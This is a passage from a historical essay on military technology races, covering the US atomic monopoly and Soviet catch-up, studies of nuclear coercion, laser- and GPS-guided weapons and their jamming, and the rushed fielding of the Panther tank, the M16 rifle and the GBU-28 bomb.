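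Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the mistake to the analysts' underestimate of Soviet uranium supplies. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and based their timetable on the American programme. They had contrary evidence from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium east every month. The United States made three to five tons a year. That much pure calcium had no use except in making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that it could yield 60 tons of uranium a month, but decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore.

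They also underestimated how much the American success helped the Soviets. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. His scientists now knew that a bomb would work. They had the US government's published account of the Manhattan Project and the plutonium bomb design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The Soviet Union, though devastated by the war, needed about four years to build a bomb, roughly as long as the Americans had taken from the MAUD report to Hiroshima. Britain, which had led the field in 1941 and then merged its work into the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952.

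Horowitz's theory of how innovations spread helps explain why the lead was so short. In his account, the bomb, unlike the carrier, required mainly money, because an air force could deliver it with bombers and crews much like those it already had. Any great power willing to pay could therefore catch up.

The window of advantage lasted 48 months if it ended with the Soviet test, or a little over five years if it ended only when the bomb got results for the Soviets. By the end of 1949 they had made enough plutonium for only three bombs. But in the autumn of 1950, when China's leaders debated entering the Korean War, those in favour argued that the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from using theirs.

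### What the monopoly bought

The bomb did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place. Communists completed their takeover there with a coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. On 24 June the Soviets cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin, without waiting until they had a bomb of their own. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but not the type that could carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

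Yet the monopoly may have limited what Stalin was willing to risk. Avey lists several retreats. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, took his troops out of Iran in 1946 and did not press his demands on Turkey. During the Berlin blockade he accepted defeat rather than attack the airlift, though his army could have overrun the Western garrisons. Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in their decisions over Berlin. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin cautious about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared seeming easy to intimidate. The bomb also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe.

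A few people wanted to use the lead more aggressively. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. It isn't clear that the United States could have carried out such a threat. In 1948 a team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so fifty bombs would have taken almost a month. When Strategic Air Command, which would have dropped the bombs, rehearsed an attack late that year, half the simulated bombs fell more than 10,000 feet from the target, too far for a bomb of Hiroshima's size to destroy it. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

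### Does nuclear superiority pay?

In *Standoffs* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann test whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. They examine 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force. They count a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and those without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had the bomb, as the United States did until 1949, the rate was 16 per cent. After allowing for other factors, they found no sign that the bomb helped, though the difference was too uncertain to show that it hurt. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that few demands matter enough to the challenger to make a nuclear threat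 believable.

Nuclear states do not appear to take on harder disputes than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent for other states. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points to a deeper problem, that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build the bomb.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He treats a crisis as a contest over which side will run the greater risk of war, and argues that the side with more weapons can accept more risk because it would lose less in a war. Suppose a side that stands firm gains 10 if its opponent backs down and loses 90 if war follows. Standing firm then makes sense while the chance of war is below 10 per cent, the point at which 0.9 × 10 equals 0.1 × 90. If a larger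 arsenal cuts the loss from war to 40, the limit rises to 20 per cent. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he finds that the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

Kroenig also criticizes his opponents' data, in which conventional military strength does not help threats succeed either. That result is strange enough to justify distrusting fine distinctions in the data. But his own evidence has worse problems. Higgins and colleagues found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that his result disappears under other reasonable choices about coding and statistics. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database he uses contain no coercive threat. Because he studies crises between two nuclear-armed states, his figures cannot measure the advantage of a nuclear monopoly.

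Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, take a position between the two. They count only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, and judge that three succeeded, including the one against Japan. They expect a large nuclear advantage to matter most when the threat comes as a surprise, since a target that already knows about the weapon will have allowed for it before entering the dispute. This fits the 1940s well, because Japan did not know about the bomb when it went to war, whereas Stalin knew about it when he blockaded Berlin. The sample is tiny, though, and Japan counts as a success only if the bomb helped bring about the surrender. Horowitz (2009) found that new nuclear states use their status in disputes more often than experienced ones, but Truman made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union.

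### The decision of 1941

Roosevelt was nonetheless right to start. In 1941 nobody in London or Washington could rule out a German bomb, and Hitler might have won the war if only Germany had one. The project cost less than one per cent of what the United States spent on the war, which was worth paying even if the chance of a German bomb was small.

This reasoning supports the modest claim that being late is dangerous. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb so that Britain could answer a German one, which meant the Allies had to avoid falling far behind but did not need a lasting lead. The argument also weakened as evidence came in. By late 1943 the officials in charge had good reason to think they were not in a race, and they could have treated the programme as a choice about the war with Japan and the peace after it, but they barely reconsidered it. Their haste also helped to create the next competitor,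 since Soviet spies had been reporting on the Allied work since 1941 and Stalin sped up his own programme once he saw the result. Soviet scientists would have built a bomb eventually, but probably not by 1949.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. He was the only scientist there to leave for that reason.

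## Precision-guided weapons, 1965–2025

Unlike an atomic bomb, an ordinary bomb has to land within a few feet of a bridge to destroy it, and in the 1960s few did. While bombing North Vietnam, the United States developed a cheap solution, a bomb that steers itself towards a spot of laser light. The country then took almost two decades to build its air campaigns around such weapons, and no rival overtook it in that time.

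### How a laser-guided bomb works

A precision-guided weapon corrects its course after release. Germany sank the Italian battleship Roma with a radio-guided bomb in 1943. The laser version began with engineers at the US Army's missile command, who by 1965 had built a pulsed laser and a detector that could pick out its spot from a distance. The Air Force paid two companies to turn these into a bomb. Autonetics had better results at first, according to Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, but Texas Instruments had a cheaper design, could afford eight test drops to its rival's four, and improved as it went. Its kit of detector and fins turned an ordinary bomb into a guided one, which worked like this:

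1. The crew of one aircraft aims a laser at the target and holds it there while circling. The light bounces off the target and spreads upwards in a cone.
2. A second aircraft dives and releases the bomb inside the cone, which is about 6,000 feet across at a height of 12,000 feet.
3. A filter in the bomb's nose lets through only the laser's wavelength, and a detector behind it has four quarters. If one quarter receives more light than the others, the bomb is heading off to one side, and the fins swing to correct it.
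4. The first crew keeps the laser on the target until the bomb arrives, about thirty seconds after release.

In combat trials in 1968, more than half of 76 laser-guided bombs hit their targets directly. The next year the Air Force dropped 1,601 of the larger type, and 61 per cent were direct hits. Pilots diving on heavily defended targets in North Vietnam with ordinary bombs had put only half of them within 500 feet. But cloud, smoke or haze could hide the laser spot, and the aircraft that circled while aiming the laser was easy to shoot at.

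### The Dragon's Jaw

The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried a railway and a road over the Song Ma river on the main supply route to the war in the South. On 3 April 1965, 79 American aircraft attacked it and failed to destroy it, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge*. By the time President Lyndon Johnson halted the bombing of that part of the country in March 1968, the Air Force and Navy had flown some 870 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft. Air University, the Air Force's staff college, gives almost the same figures. *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes*, a 1972 news agency report in Pacific Stars and Stripes, gives more than 1,000 aircraft and 30 losses, perhaps because officials were including raids on nearby targets.

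President Richard Nixon resumed the bombing after North Vietnam invaded the South in the spring of 1972. On 27 April cloud ruled out laser guidance, so the crews used five television-guided bombs, which closed the bridge without dropping a span. On 13 May, in clear weather, 14 F-4 Phantoms attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs of 2,000 or 3,000 pounds and 48 unguided bombs. They knocked one span off its abutment, and the news report recorded no losses. No train crossed for the rest of the year, though the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again and the Americans had to attack again.

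The 1972 bombing campaign depended on six laser pods that let a crew keep the beam on the target while manoeuvring, and the Air Force lost two of them in July. Laser-guided bombs wrecked bridges all over North Vietnam that summer and made it harder to supply the invasion of the South, but North Vietnam won the war three years later.

### How many bombs a target needs

Airmen measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half the bombs fall. A 2,000-pound bomb has to land within about 20 feet of most targets to destroy them. If the misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one bomb lands close enough is

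chance per bomb = 1 − 0.5^((20 ÷ CEP)²)

and the number of bombs needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success is

bombs needed = log 0.1 ÷ log (1 − chance per bomb)

| | CEP | Chance per bomb | Bombs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive-bombing over North Vietnam, 1965–68 | 500 feet | 0.11 per cent | about 2,080 |
| F-16 with a computing bombsight, from 18,000 feet, 1991 | 127 feet | 1.7 per cent | 134 |
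| Laser-guided bombs, 1969 | not used | 61 per cent, as measured | 3 |

The F-16 figure is Watts's estimate of a typical miss, treated here as a CEP. The table's figures apply to a small target such as a gun pit. The Thanh Hoa bridge was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide, so ordinary bombs hit it, but not often enough at the same weak point to bring it down. The table also omits aircraft losses. Using fewer bombs means fewer flights over enemy guns, and at Thanh Hoa's loss rate, avoiding eighty flights would have saved one aircraft on average.

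### Nineteen years

After 1972 the Air Force nonetheless went back to planning mainly around unguided bombs, partly for good reasons. John Vogt, who had commanded the 1972 campaign and then took over the American air forces in Europe, pointed out in 1975 that Europe had darkness or extremely bad weather for nine months of the year. In an eleven-day campaign over North Vietnam in December 1972, his crews had been able to use lasers during only one eight-hour period.

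Watts gives more weight to habit and status. Fighter pilots earned respect for accurate dive-bombing, which counted for less if the bomb steered itself, and Air Force leaders preferred buying aircraft to buying munitions. The F-16 had a computer that showed the pilot where an ordinary bomb would land, and the aircraft did so well on practice ranges that many officers thought guided bombs hardly worth the money. But those scores depended on releasing bombs at low altitude, within reach of guns and small missiles. In 1985 the Air Force secretary stopped production of a new generation of laser-guided bombs after the service had bought less than a tenth of the planned number. In the late 1980s the Air Force and Navy successfully tested cheap guidance kits that would have worked through cloud, then ignored them until after the Gulf War.

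The effect of the delay is hard to judge, because the United States fought no large air war in those years. It did acquire much of the equipment and training that guided bombing depends on. Infrared sensors let crews find targets at night and automatically kept the laser on the target. The F-117 stealth aircraft reflected so little radar energy that it could reach well-defended targets. From 1975 the Air Force held large mock air battles in Nevada, and in the early 1980s the Army opened a desert training centre in California where visiting units fought a resident force that used Soviet tactics. Vogt had begun the 1972 campaign with six modern laser pods, whereas in 1991 Charles Horner, the air commander in the Gulf, had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and guide bombs to them.

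### What the Soviet General Staff foresaw

Americans had some of the ideas first, but Soviet officers thought harder than American airmen in these years about how guided weapons would change war. A 1975 Pentagon study argued that very accurate conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones for some purposes. From 1978 a programme called Assault Breaker tested a system in which an airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front and missiles would scatter small homing warheads over them. The Soviet General Staff discussed the threat in its classified journal and ran exercises that assumed NATO already had such weapons.

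Soviet theorists used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system that joined long-range sensors and automated command to guided weapons, so that a force could find a distant target and hit it before it moved. In 1984, months before he lost his post as chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov predicted that such systems would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect.

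The Soviet Union could not build much of what its officers described. It was weakest in microelectronics, on which the sensors and automated command depended. Assault Breaker was meant to exploit that weakness against the Warsaw Pact, which had about three times as many tanks, guns and armoured carriers as NATO. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as designed, but in the late 1980s Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term comparisons of military power, took up the Soviet idea and wrote of a "revolution in military affairs". The Soviet Union had the clearer theory but got the least out of it, as one would expect from Adamsky's comparison of the three countries.

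### The Gulf War and its auditors

In January and February 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with a 43-day air campaign and 100 hours of fighting on the ground. About 92 per cent of the munitions it used were unguided, although television viewers saw laser-guided bombs travel down ventilator shafts. The other 8 per cent accounted for about 84 per cent of the cost, because a laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 and an unguided one cost $649.

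These figures are from *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO compared the claims of the Pentagon and the manufacturers with the war's records.

- **F-117 accuracy.** The Pentagon reported that 80 per cent of the F-117's bombs hit. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked support or conflicted with other data, and put the rate between 55 and 80 per cent. The aircraft also released bombs on only 75 per cent of planned strikes. The chance that a planned strike hit its target was therefore between 0.75 × 0.55 and 0.75 × 0.80, or 41 to 60 per cent.
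- **The first night.** Lockheed, which built the F-117, credited it with striking 37 targets and causing the collapse of Iraq's air defences. The crews reported hits on 21 of the 37, and the defences went on shooting down aircraft at much the same rate until the fifth day.
- **"One target, one bomb."** Texas Instruments used this slogan for its newest guidance kit. GAO looked at 20 targets and found none on which crews had dropped only one bomb. The average was four.

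At a hit rate of 55 per cent, four bombs have a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit, so four bombs per target is roughly what we should expect. The slogan was false, but four bombs per target is still a huge improvement on 134. Watts similarly argues that even the lower hit rate was enough to change air warfare. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* was angrier. It found it "difficult to imagine worse military advice" than GAO's first summary, which it read as implying that stealth and guided bombs had done no better than older, cheaper weapons. GAO did acknowledge that the new weapons' performance may well have been unprecedented.

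The auditors' most damaging point was that the war had been an easy test. The coalition had nearly six months to prepare and fought over open desert. The Iraqis used few if any electronic countermeasures and hardly contested the air.

Nobody can say exactly how much damage guided weapons did, because intelligence analysts assessed only 357 of the 862 strategic targets GAO studied, and crews often attacked the same target with both guided and unguided bombs. Watts, who led the Air Force survey's work on the effects of bombing, attributes most of the damage visible in the target files to guided weapons. Guided weapons certainly broke open concrete aircraft shelters that most observers had thought nearly invulnerable, and engineers built a new bunker-busting bomb during the war. They were much less useful when the Americans did not know where to aim. The planners had identified fewer than 15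 per cent of Iraq's nuclear facilities, and the hunt for mobile missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. When the ground attack began, more than 70 per cent of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were intact.

### Skill and technology

Those tanks did little harm. About 240 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops died in combat. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argues that the new technology and the difference in skill between the two sides multiplied each other's effect. He rejects the usual explanations that advanced technology beat the Iraqis from a distance or that they were too demoralised, badly trained or outnumbered to fight. Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand gave little protection and showed the Americans where to aim. Against older weapons, the Iraqis might have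 lost some tanks through this mistake. They lost whole units because American tanks had thermal sights, which pick out heat through dust and darkness and allowed hits at 3,000 metres. In computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose steeply if the Iraqis made fewer mistakes or if the Americans lacked their best equipment.

Readers disagree about what this implies. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, an essay on Pentagon reform, takes Biddle to mean that the difference in skill was the main cause. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) stresses the combination, and notes that China's armed forces studied the war closely but drew lessons mostly about technology and joint operations, and much less about training.

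Critics objected that Biddle gave the bombing too little credit. They have a point, because weeks of bombing left many Iraqi conscripts hungry and ready to surrender. But the Republican Guard still had most of its tanks, and some of its units stood and fought, so bombing cannot explain why they achieved so little. The simulations are weaker evidence than they look, since they could reproduce only what their designers already understood about the battle. Still, Biddle gives a good reason not to expect the results of 1991 against a competent army, which would make fewer of the mistakes that let the new weapons work so well.

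### Satellite guidance, 1999–2021

Cloud spoiled many attacks in the 1991 Gulf War. On the second day, 22 of 42 laser-guided bombs from F-117s missed because of weather. In response, the Air Force developed the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of map coordinates using the Global Positioning System (GPS). American bombers first used it against Serbia in 1999, and nearly 90 per cent of the bombs landed within about 13 metres of their aim points. A kit and bomb together cost about $33,000, a sixtieth of the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile.

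About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were guided. On 7 April a bomber tried to kill Saddam Hussein by hitting a building in Baghdad twelve minutes after commanders decided to attack it, but he survived. Accurate bombs still depended on good information and practice. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, about half the laser-guided bombs that US Navy aircraft dropped on air-defence targets missed, partly because crews had seldom trained with them.

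Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the air campaigns of the 1990s persuaded many Americans that they could reach their goals largely through air power. In both Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States overthrew the government within weeks and then faced an insurgency for years. From the middle of 2003, Iraqi insurgents forced American troops to fight at close range in cities, where crews could hit any house with a guided bomb but still had to find out which house held the enemy. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Watts had argued in 2007 that American superiority in open battle left enemies of the United States two main options, nuclear weapons or the methods of insurgents and terrorists.

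### Copies and jammers

Many countries bought or made individual guided weapons. Copying the whole American system, with its satellites, radar aircraft and stealth bombers, was much more expensive, and Watts expected only the United States to have one for perhaps another decade or two. He thought only China had the resources to compete, and that it would concentrate first on keeping American forces at a distance. As he expected, China built missiles to threaten American carriers and bases in the western Pacific. In 2020 it also completed its own global navigation satellite system. Russia fired cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria in October 2015. In 2022 it launched hundreds of guided missiles at Ukraine in the first weeks of its invasion and still failed to take Kyiv.

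Russia had more success against other people's guided weapons. A GPS signal is extremely faint by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown it out. The weapon must then rely on inertial sensors, which work out its position by adding up its own movements. A small, steady error in measuring acceleration grows quickly:

drift = ½ × error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts a shell 18 metres off course after a minute. In 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, rated the American Excalibur artillery shell as accurate to less than 10 metres.

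Ukraine received Excalibur shells in 2022, and they worked well at first. A Ukrainian study covered nearly 3,000 fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post, the share that hit fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, though the data for the later months were incomplete. By the same arithmetic as for the bombs, a gun crew that wanted a 90 per cent chance of a hit needed 3 shells in January and 38 in August. Two artillery commanders told reporters that the army had stopped using the shells, according to The Japan Times (2024). A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that Russian jamming had also affected guided rockets. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, discusses leaked American documents that suggest JDAMs were missing too.

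The United States had adopted satellite guidance so that its weapons could strike through cloud, but this made them vulnerable to jamming that does not affect laser seekers. GAO reported in 1997 that some experts feared the newest Tomahawk could be jammed. The vulnerability mattered little while the United States fought enemies with few jammers. In Ukraine, where Russia jammed satellite signals heavily, gunners came to rely more on small drones.

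### A long window

| | First fielding | Effective use | Rival's working copy or countermeasure | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, guided weapons against regular armies | 1968 | January 1991 | October 2015, Russian cruise missiles in Syria | nearly 25 years |
| United States, guided weapons in Iraq | 1968 | January 1991 | mid-2003, insurgency in the cities | about 12 years |
| Ukraine, Excalibur shells | 2022 | by January 2023 | August 2023, jamming | at least 7 months |

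The dates in the first row are debatable. Laser-guided bombs worked against bridges in May 1972, and counting from then would add almost nineteen years to the window, though the Air Force had little interest in using them for most of that time. The Russian strikes in Syria copied one part of the American system, so a strict reader could argue that the window lasted longer.

On either count, this is the longest lead in any of the cases so far, and it gives some support to the idea that a leader can stay ahead. But the United States did not get it by hurrying. It had the guided bomb in 1968 and delayed for two decades while the Soviet Union, which had understood the idea, lacked the electronics and then the money to compete. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, no country that wanted to challenge the United States could afford to for years, so the length of the lead is weak evidence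 for the value of an early start. Iraq's experience is better evidence for the modest claim that being late is dangerous. Its army had no comparable weapons and no way to counter them, and the coalition destroyed much of it in six weeks.

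## Four weapons rushed into service: the Panther, the M16, the GBU-28 and the Patriot

The United States had been slow to adopt guided bombs, but in February 1991 it designed a new one, the GBU-28, and dropped it on Iraq in about two weeks. Haste did no harm in that case, but it did a great deal of harm with the German Panther tank and the American M16 rifle. People often blame haste for the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, though the Patriot had been in service for 19 years by then.

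An army normally takes several steps before using a new weapon in combat. Engineers test prototypes and correct their faults. Ordinary soldiers try the weapon in realistic battlefield conditions. Units train with it, first as crews and then in large formations, while supply staff stockpile spare parts and ammunition. A government in a hurry can shorten any of these steps, and the harm depends largely on which ones it shortens.

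### The Panther at Kursk, 1943

German tank crews met the Soviet T-34 in the summer of 1941 and found it better than their own tanks in almost every way. Some officers wanted to copy it exactly. According to *Testing and Fielding of the Panther Tank and Lessons for Force XXI* (Womack, 1997), German industry could not make the T-34's aluminium diesel engine fast enough, so two firms drew up new designs. On 11 May 1942 a committee chose the design from the engineering company MAN, having ranked the ability to start mass production by December 1942 above every other requirement, including quality. Hitler approved the choice within days but insisted on thicker frontal armour, which added weight to an already heavy tank.

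MAN almost met the deadline, finishing the first tanks in January 1943, according to History of War's *Panzerkampfwagen V Panther*. That month the army sent two of them straight to a battalion that would take them into battle, so the same men had to test, repair and train on the same tanks at the same time. The motor that turned the turret was too weak. With the hatches shut, fumes filled the turret after a few shots. Fuel and oil leaked onto hot engines and caught fire, and the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks, kept breaking. In April and May the army sent all the Panthers away for rebuilding, which fixed only some of these faults. When Heinz Guderian, the inspector of tank troops, visited in the first half of June, inspectors had accepted only 65 of about 200 as technically sound.

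The crews spent much of this time helping with the overhaul. They trained in platoons of five tanks and hardly at all in companies or battalions. *Panthers at Kursk 1943* (Mike's Research, 2019) recounts that they could not keep written notes, for secrecy, and had to memorise everything. The regiment reached its assembly area in Russia on 3 July, two days before the attack. It was too close to the front to test its radios, and the brigade commander seems to have had one day with the regiment.

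Guderian had warned Hitler against this. Hitler had sent the first few Tiger heavy tanks into action near Leningrad in September 1942, and the army lost tanks and the secrecy of the new design for nothing. The Panthers went into a much bigger battle, an offensive meant to cut off a bulge in the front around the city of Kursk. On the first morning, the division they were supporting came to a flooded, mined ravine and looked for another crossing, but nobody told the Panther units. Their leading companies drove in and got stuck, and Soviet artillery shelled them. Infantry who had been waiting for the tanks attacked without them and suffered heavy losses.

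| Date (July 1943) | Panthers ready for action |
|---|---|
| 4th | 200 |
| 5th, morning | 184 |
| 6th, morning | 166 |
| 6th, evening | 40 |
| 7th, evening | 20 |
| 10th, evening | 10 |
| 11th, evening | 38 |
| 13th | 43 |

The Dupuy Institute's *Appendix II* (2021) gives the figure of 40 for the evening of the 6th, while Womack dates it a day later. The number rose again because repair crews could fix up to 25 tanks a day.

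The records do not show clearly how many of the Panthers broke down, although breakdown is the usual account of what happened to them. On the evening of 10 July, 190 of the 200 were out of action. Mines and gunfire had disabled 79, and mechanical faults 46, including two that burned on the way to the front. The remaining 65 were back from repair or nearly so, and nobody had recorded what was wrong with them. Mechanical failures therefore made up between 24 per cent (46 of 190) and 58 per cent (111 of 190) of the total, depending on how many of the 65 had broken down. A quartermaster's return for the same day gives a higher share, 54 tanks out of 76, but The Dupuy Institute treats that return as incomplete. Haste also contributed to the combat losses, which include tanks that drove into a mined ravine because nobody had scouted the ground or checked the radios.

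The Panther was effective in combat. Its gun hit T-34s at 1,500 to 2,000 metres, and the regiment claimed 263 Soviet tanks, though crews nearly always claim too many. Guderian reported that the tank had proved itself and that the army should have expected breakdowns after so few trials. He had reasons to defend his own branch and the tank industry, but the Panther's later history supports him. Engineers strengthened the final drives and improved the cooling, and a revised model went into production in September 1943, after factories had built about 840 of the first type. Many historians rank the Panther among the best tanks of the war.

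If Germany had waited until the autumn to use the Panther, it would have fought at Kursk without the tank and lost little by it. Hitler had already postponed the offensive from the spring to July, partly to have more Panthers. The Soviets had known the plan since April and used the time to lay an average of 2,400 anti-tank mines per square mile. *Kursk Operation Simulation and Validation Exercise* (Bauman, 1998) found that on the southern side of the bulge, where the Panthers fought, the Soviets began with twice as many tanks as the Germans and the German advance never passed 46 kilometres. Two hundred reliable Panthers might have gone further but would probably not have changed the result. Using the Panther at Kursk also let the Soviets study it. Their specialists examined 31 wrecks in late July, and the Soviets later fired a T-34's gun at one captured Panther and gave another to Britain.

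### The M16 in Vietnam, 1964–1967

The engineer Eugene Stoner designed the M16, a light rifle, in the late 1950s, and its early models worked well. Its troubles began when the US Army prepared to buy it in large numbers. Some of the gas from each shot travels back through a tube and drives the bolt, which pulls out the empty cartridge case and loads the next round. The powder therefore sets the timing of the mechanism.

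In 1964 the manufacturer, Du Pont, told the Army that it could not mass-produce the original powder to the required standard. Most ammunition after that came from Olin Mathieson, which used a different type of powder called ball propellant, according to Time's *defense powder pains*. Ball propellant was cheaper, because manufacturers could make it from stocks left over from the Second World War. But it drove the bolt faster, so the extractor pulled at the cartridge case while the case was still gripping the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge. It also left more dirt in the mechanism. Bartocci, a writer on small arms, thinks the choice of powder was reasonable, but that it was a mistake to send the new ammunition to Vietnam before anyone had tested it properly with the rifle.

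Bartocci blames the chamber even more. The Army had not plated it with chrome, although it had learned in the Pacific war that bare steel rusts in tropical damp. Rust pitted the chamber, the brass case swelled into the pits when the round fired, and the case stuck. Sometimes the extractor tore the rim off the case. According to Pew Pew Tactical, a firearms website, the soldier then had to remove the magazine, lock the bolt back and knock the case out with a rod pushed down the barrel. He could do that only if he had been issued a rod.

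Many soldiers lacked both the equipment and the training to keep the M16 clean. The Army was replacing its old rifle as the war grew, and AmmoLand's *Story Behind the M16 Comic Book Manual* (2019) reports that some whole units received M16s only ten days before they left for Vietnam. An Army survey team there found men who had learned to shoot the rifle but had little or no training in maintaining it. Another team examined rifles that units had handed in for maintenance and estimated from the pitting that a tenth of all M16s in the country would need a new barrel every three months. The firearms blog WeaponsMan points out that this sample probably overstated the problem, because soldiers do not hand in rifles that work.

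How often the rifle jammed depended heavily on where people measured it. In acceptance tests it malfunctioned about once in 1,922 rounds. In trials in the Panamanian jungle, the average was once in 296. If each round has the same chance of failing, the chance of at least one malfunction is

chance = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ rounds per malfunction)^(rounds fired)

A soldier who fires 200 rounds in a fight would have a 10 per cent chance of a malfunction at the first rate and a 49 per cent chance at the second. An inspector who saw only the acceptance figures would have had no reason to hold the rifle back.

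Soldiers wrote home about the M16's malfunctions, and their parents sent the letters to Congress. On 3 May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee set up a subcommittee under Richard Ichord, a Democrat from Missouri. In August the Pentagon acknowledged a "serious increase in frequency of malfunctions". The committee published its *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) on 19 October. The subcommittee judged the rifle a good design that the Army had mismanaged. It held ball propellant mainly responsible for the malfunctions and concluded that no test results had justified the switch to that powder.

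In its own 1966 survey, the Army had instead blamed poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. The two explanations are compatible, since lacking a cleaning kit matters more when a rifle gets dirty faster. Later tests also weaken the case against the powder itself. Once the Army had fitted a new buffer, a weight that slows the bolt, the M16 was more reliable with ball propellant than with the original type. The rifle could be made to work with either powder, but the Army had at first changed the powder without adapting the rifle.

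The fixes were simple. The Army fitted the new buffer, plated the chamber and later the whole barrel, and issued cleaning kits and a comic-book manual drawn by the cartoonist Will Eisner. In 1967 it had to modify about 135,000 rifles in Vietnam alone. The corrected M16 became popular, and versions of it stayed in service for decades.

Haste explains why soldiers went to war with an M16 they barely knew. It is a weaker explanation for the problem with the powder, because the Army switched powders in 1964, at least a year before the rifle reached its combat units in large numbers. A few weeks of firing the new ammunition in a hot, wet place would probably have exposed the problem.

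### The GBU-28, February 1991

During the air campaign against Iraq, the US Air Force found that its standard 2,000-pound bunker-busting bomb could not reach the deepest command bunkers. It needed a longer, heavier bomb that would keep more of its speed through earth and concrete, and engineers built one from existing parts. They cut the casing from surplus Army 8-inch howitzer barrels, which are made of very strong steel. The nose and explosive came from the standard bunker-buster, according to CMANO-DB, a weapons database. The engineers adapted the laser guidance to fit the new shape, using the generation of kits whose production the Air Force secretary had stopped in 1985. The finished bomb was nearly ten feet long and weighed 4,700 pounds.

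A chronology by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, gives the steps:

- **14 February.** The Air Force gave the go-ahead. Laboratory staff poured the explosive by hand into a bomb body that stood partly buried in the ground.
- **16 and 17 February.** It received the first two bombs.
- **20 February.** An aircraft dropped one to test the guidance software and fins. A flight test also showed that the bomb could go more than 100 feet into earth.
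- **26 February.** A rocket sled drove a bomb through more than 20 feet of concrete.
- **27 February.** Two bombs reached the war, and F-111F aircraft dropped both the same day. One hit its aim point and the other missed.

Air Power Australia's *GBU 28* puts the decision a day earlier. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 28 days for the whole effort, probably including the design work before the go-ahead. Bombs of this type normally take much longer. The Air Force finished the planned flight trials of the GBU-72, a successor in the same weight class, in October 2021 and still planned more development and operational tests for the following year. The far larger GBU-57, which American bombers dropped on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, took two decades of work, according to Defense.info's *From Development to Deployment*.

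The engineers skipped most of the normal programme but tested the two unknowns that could have made the bomb useless: whether a gun barrel would survive the impact and whether the old guidance would steer the new shape. Sandia Lab News' *How TTR Helped the Air Force Ready a New Bomb* (1991) describes the drop trials in Nevada as critical even for a crash project. The crews already knew how to guide laser bombs and needed little new training. It also did not matter whether the bomb would still work after ten years in storage.

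The gain was small. The ceasefire came the next morning, but destroying one bunker did not bring it about. One hit in two drops is also weak evidence that the bomb was reliable. The effort was a success because the Air Force had little to lose by trying. If both bombs had missed, it would have lost a few weeks of laboratory work and risked two aircraft for nothing.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

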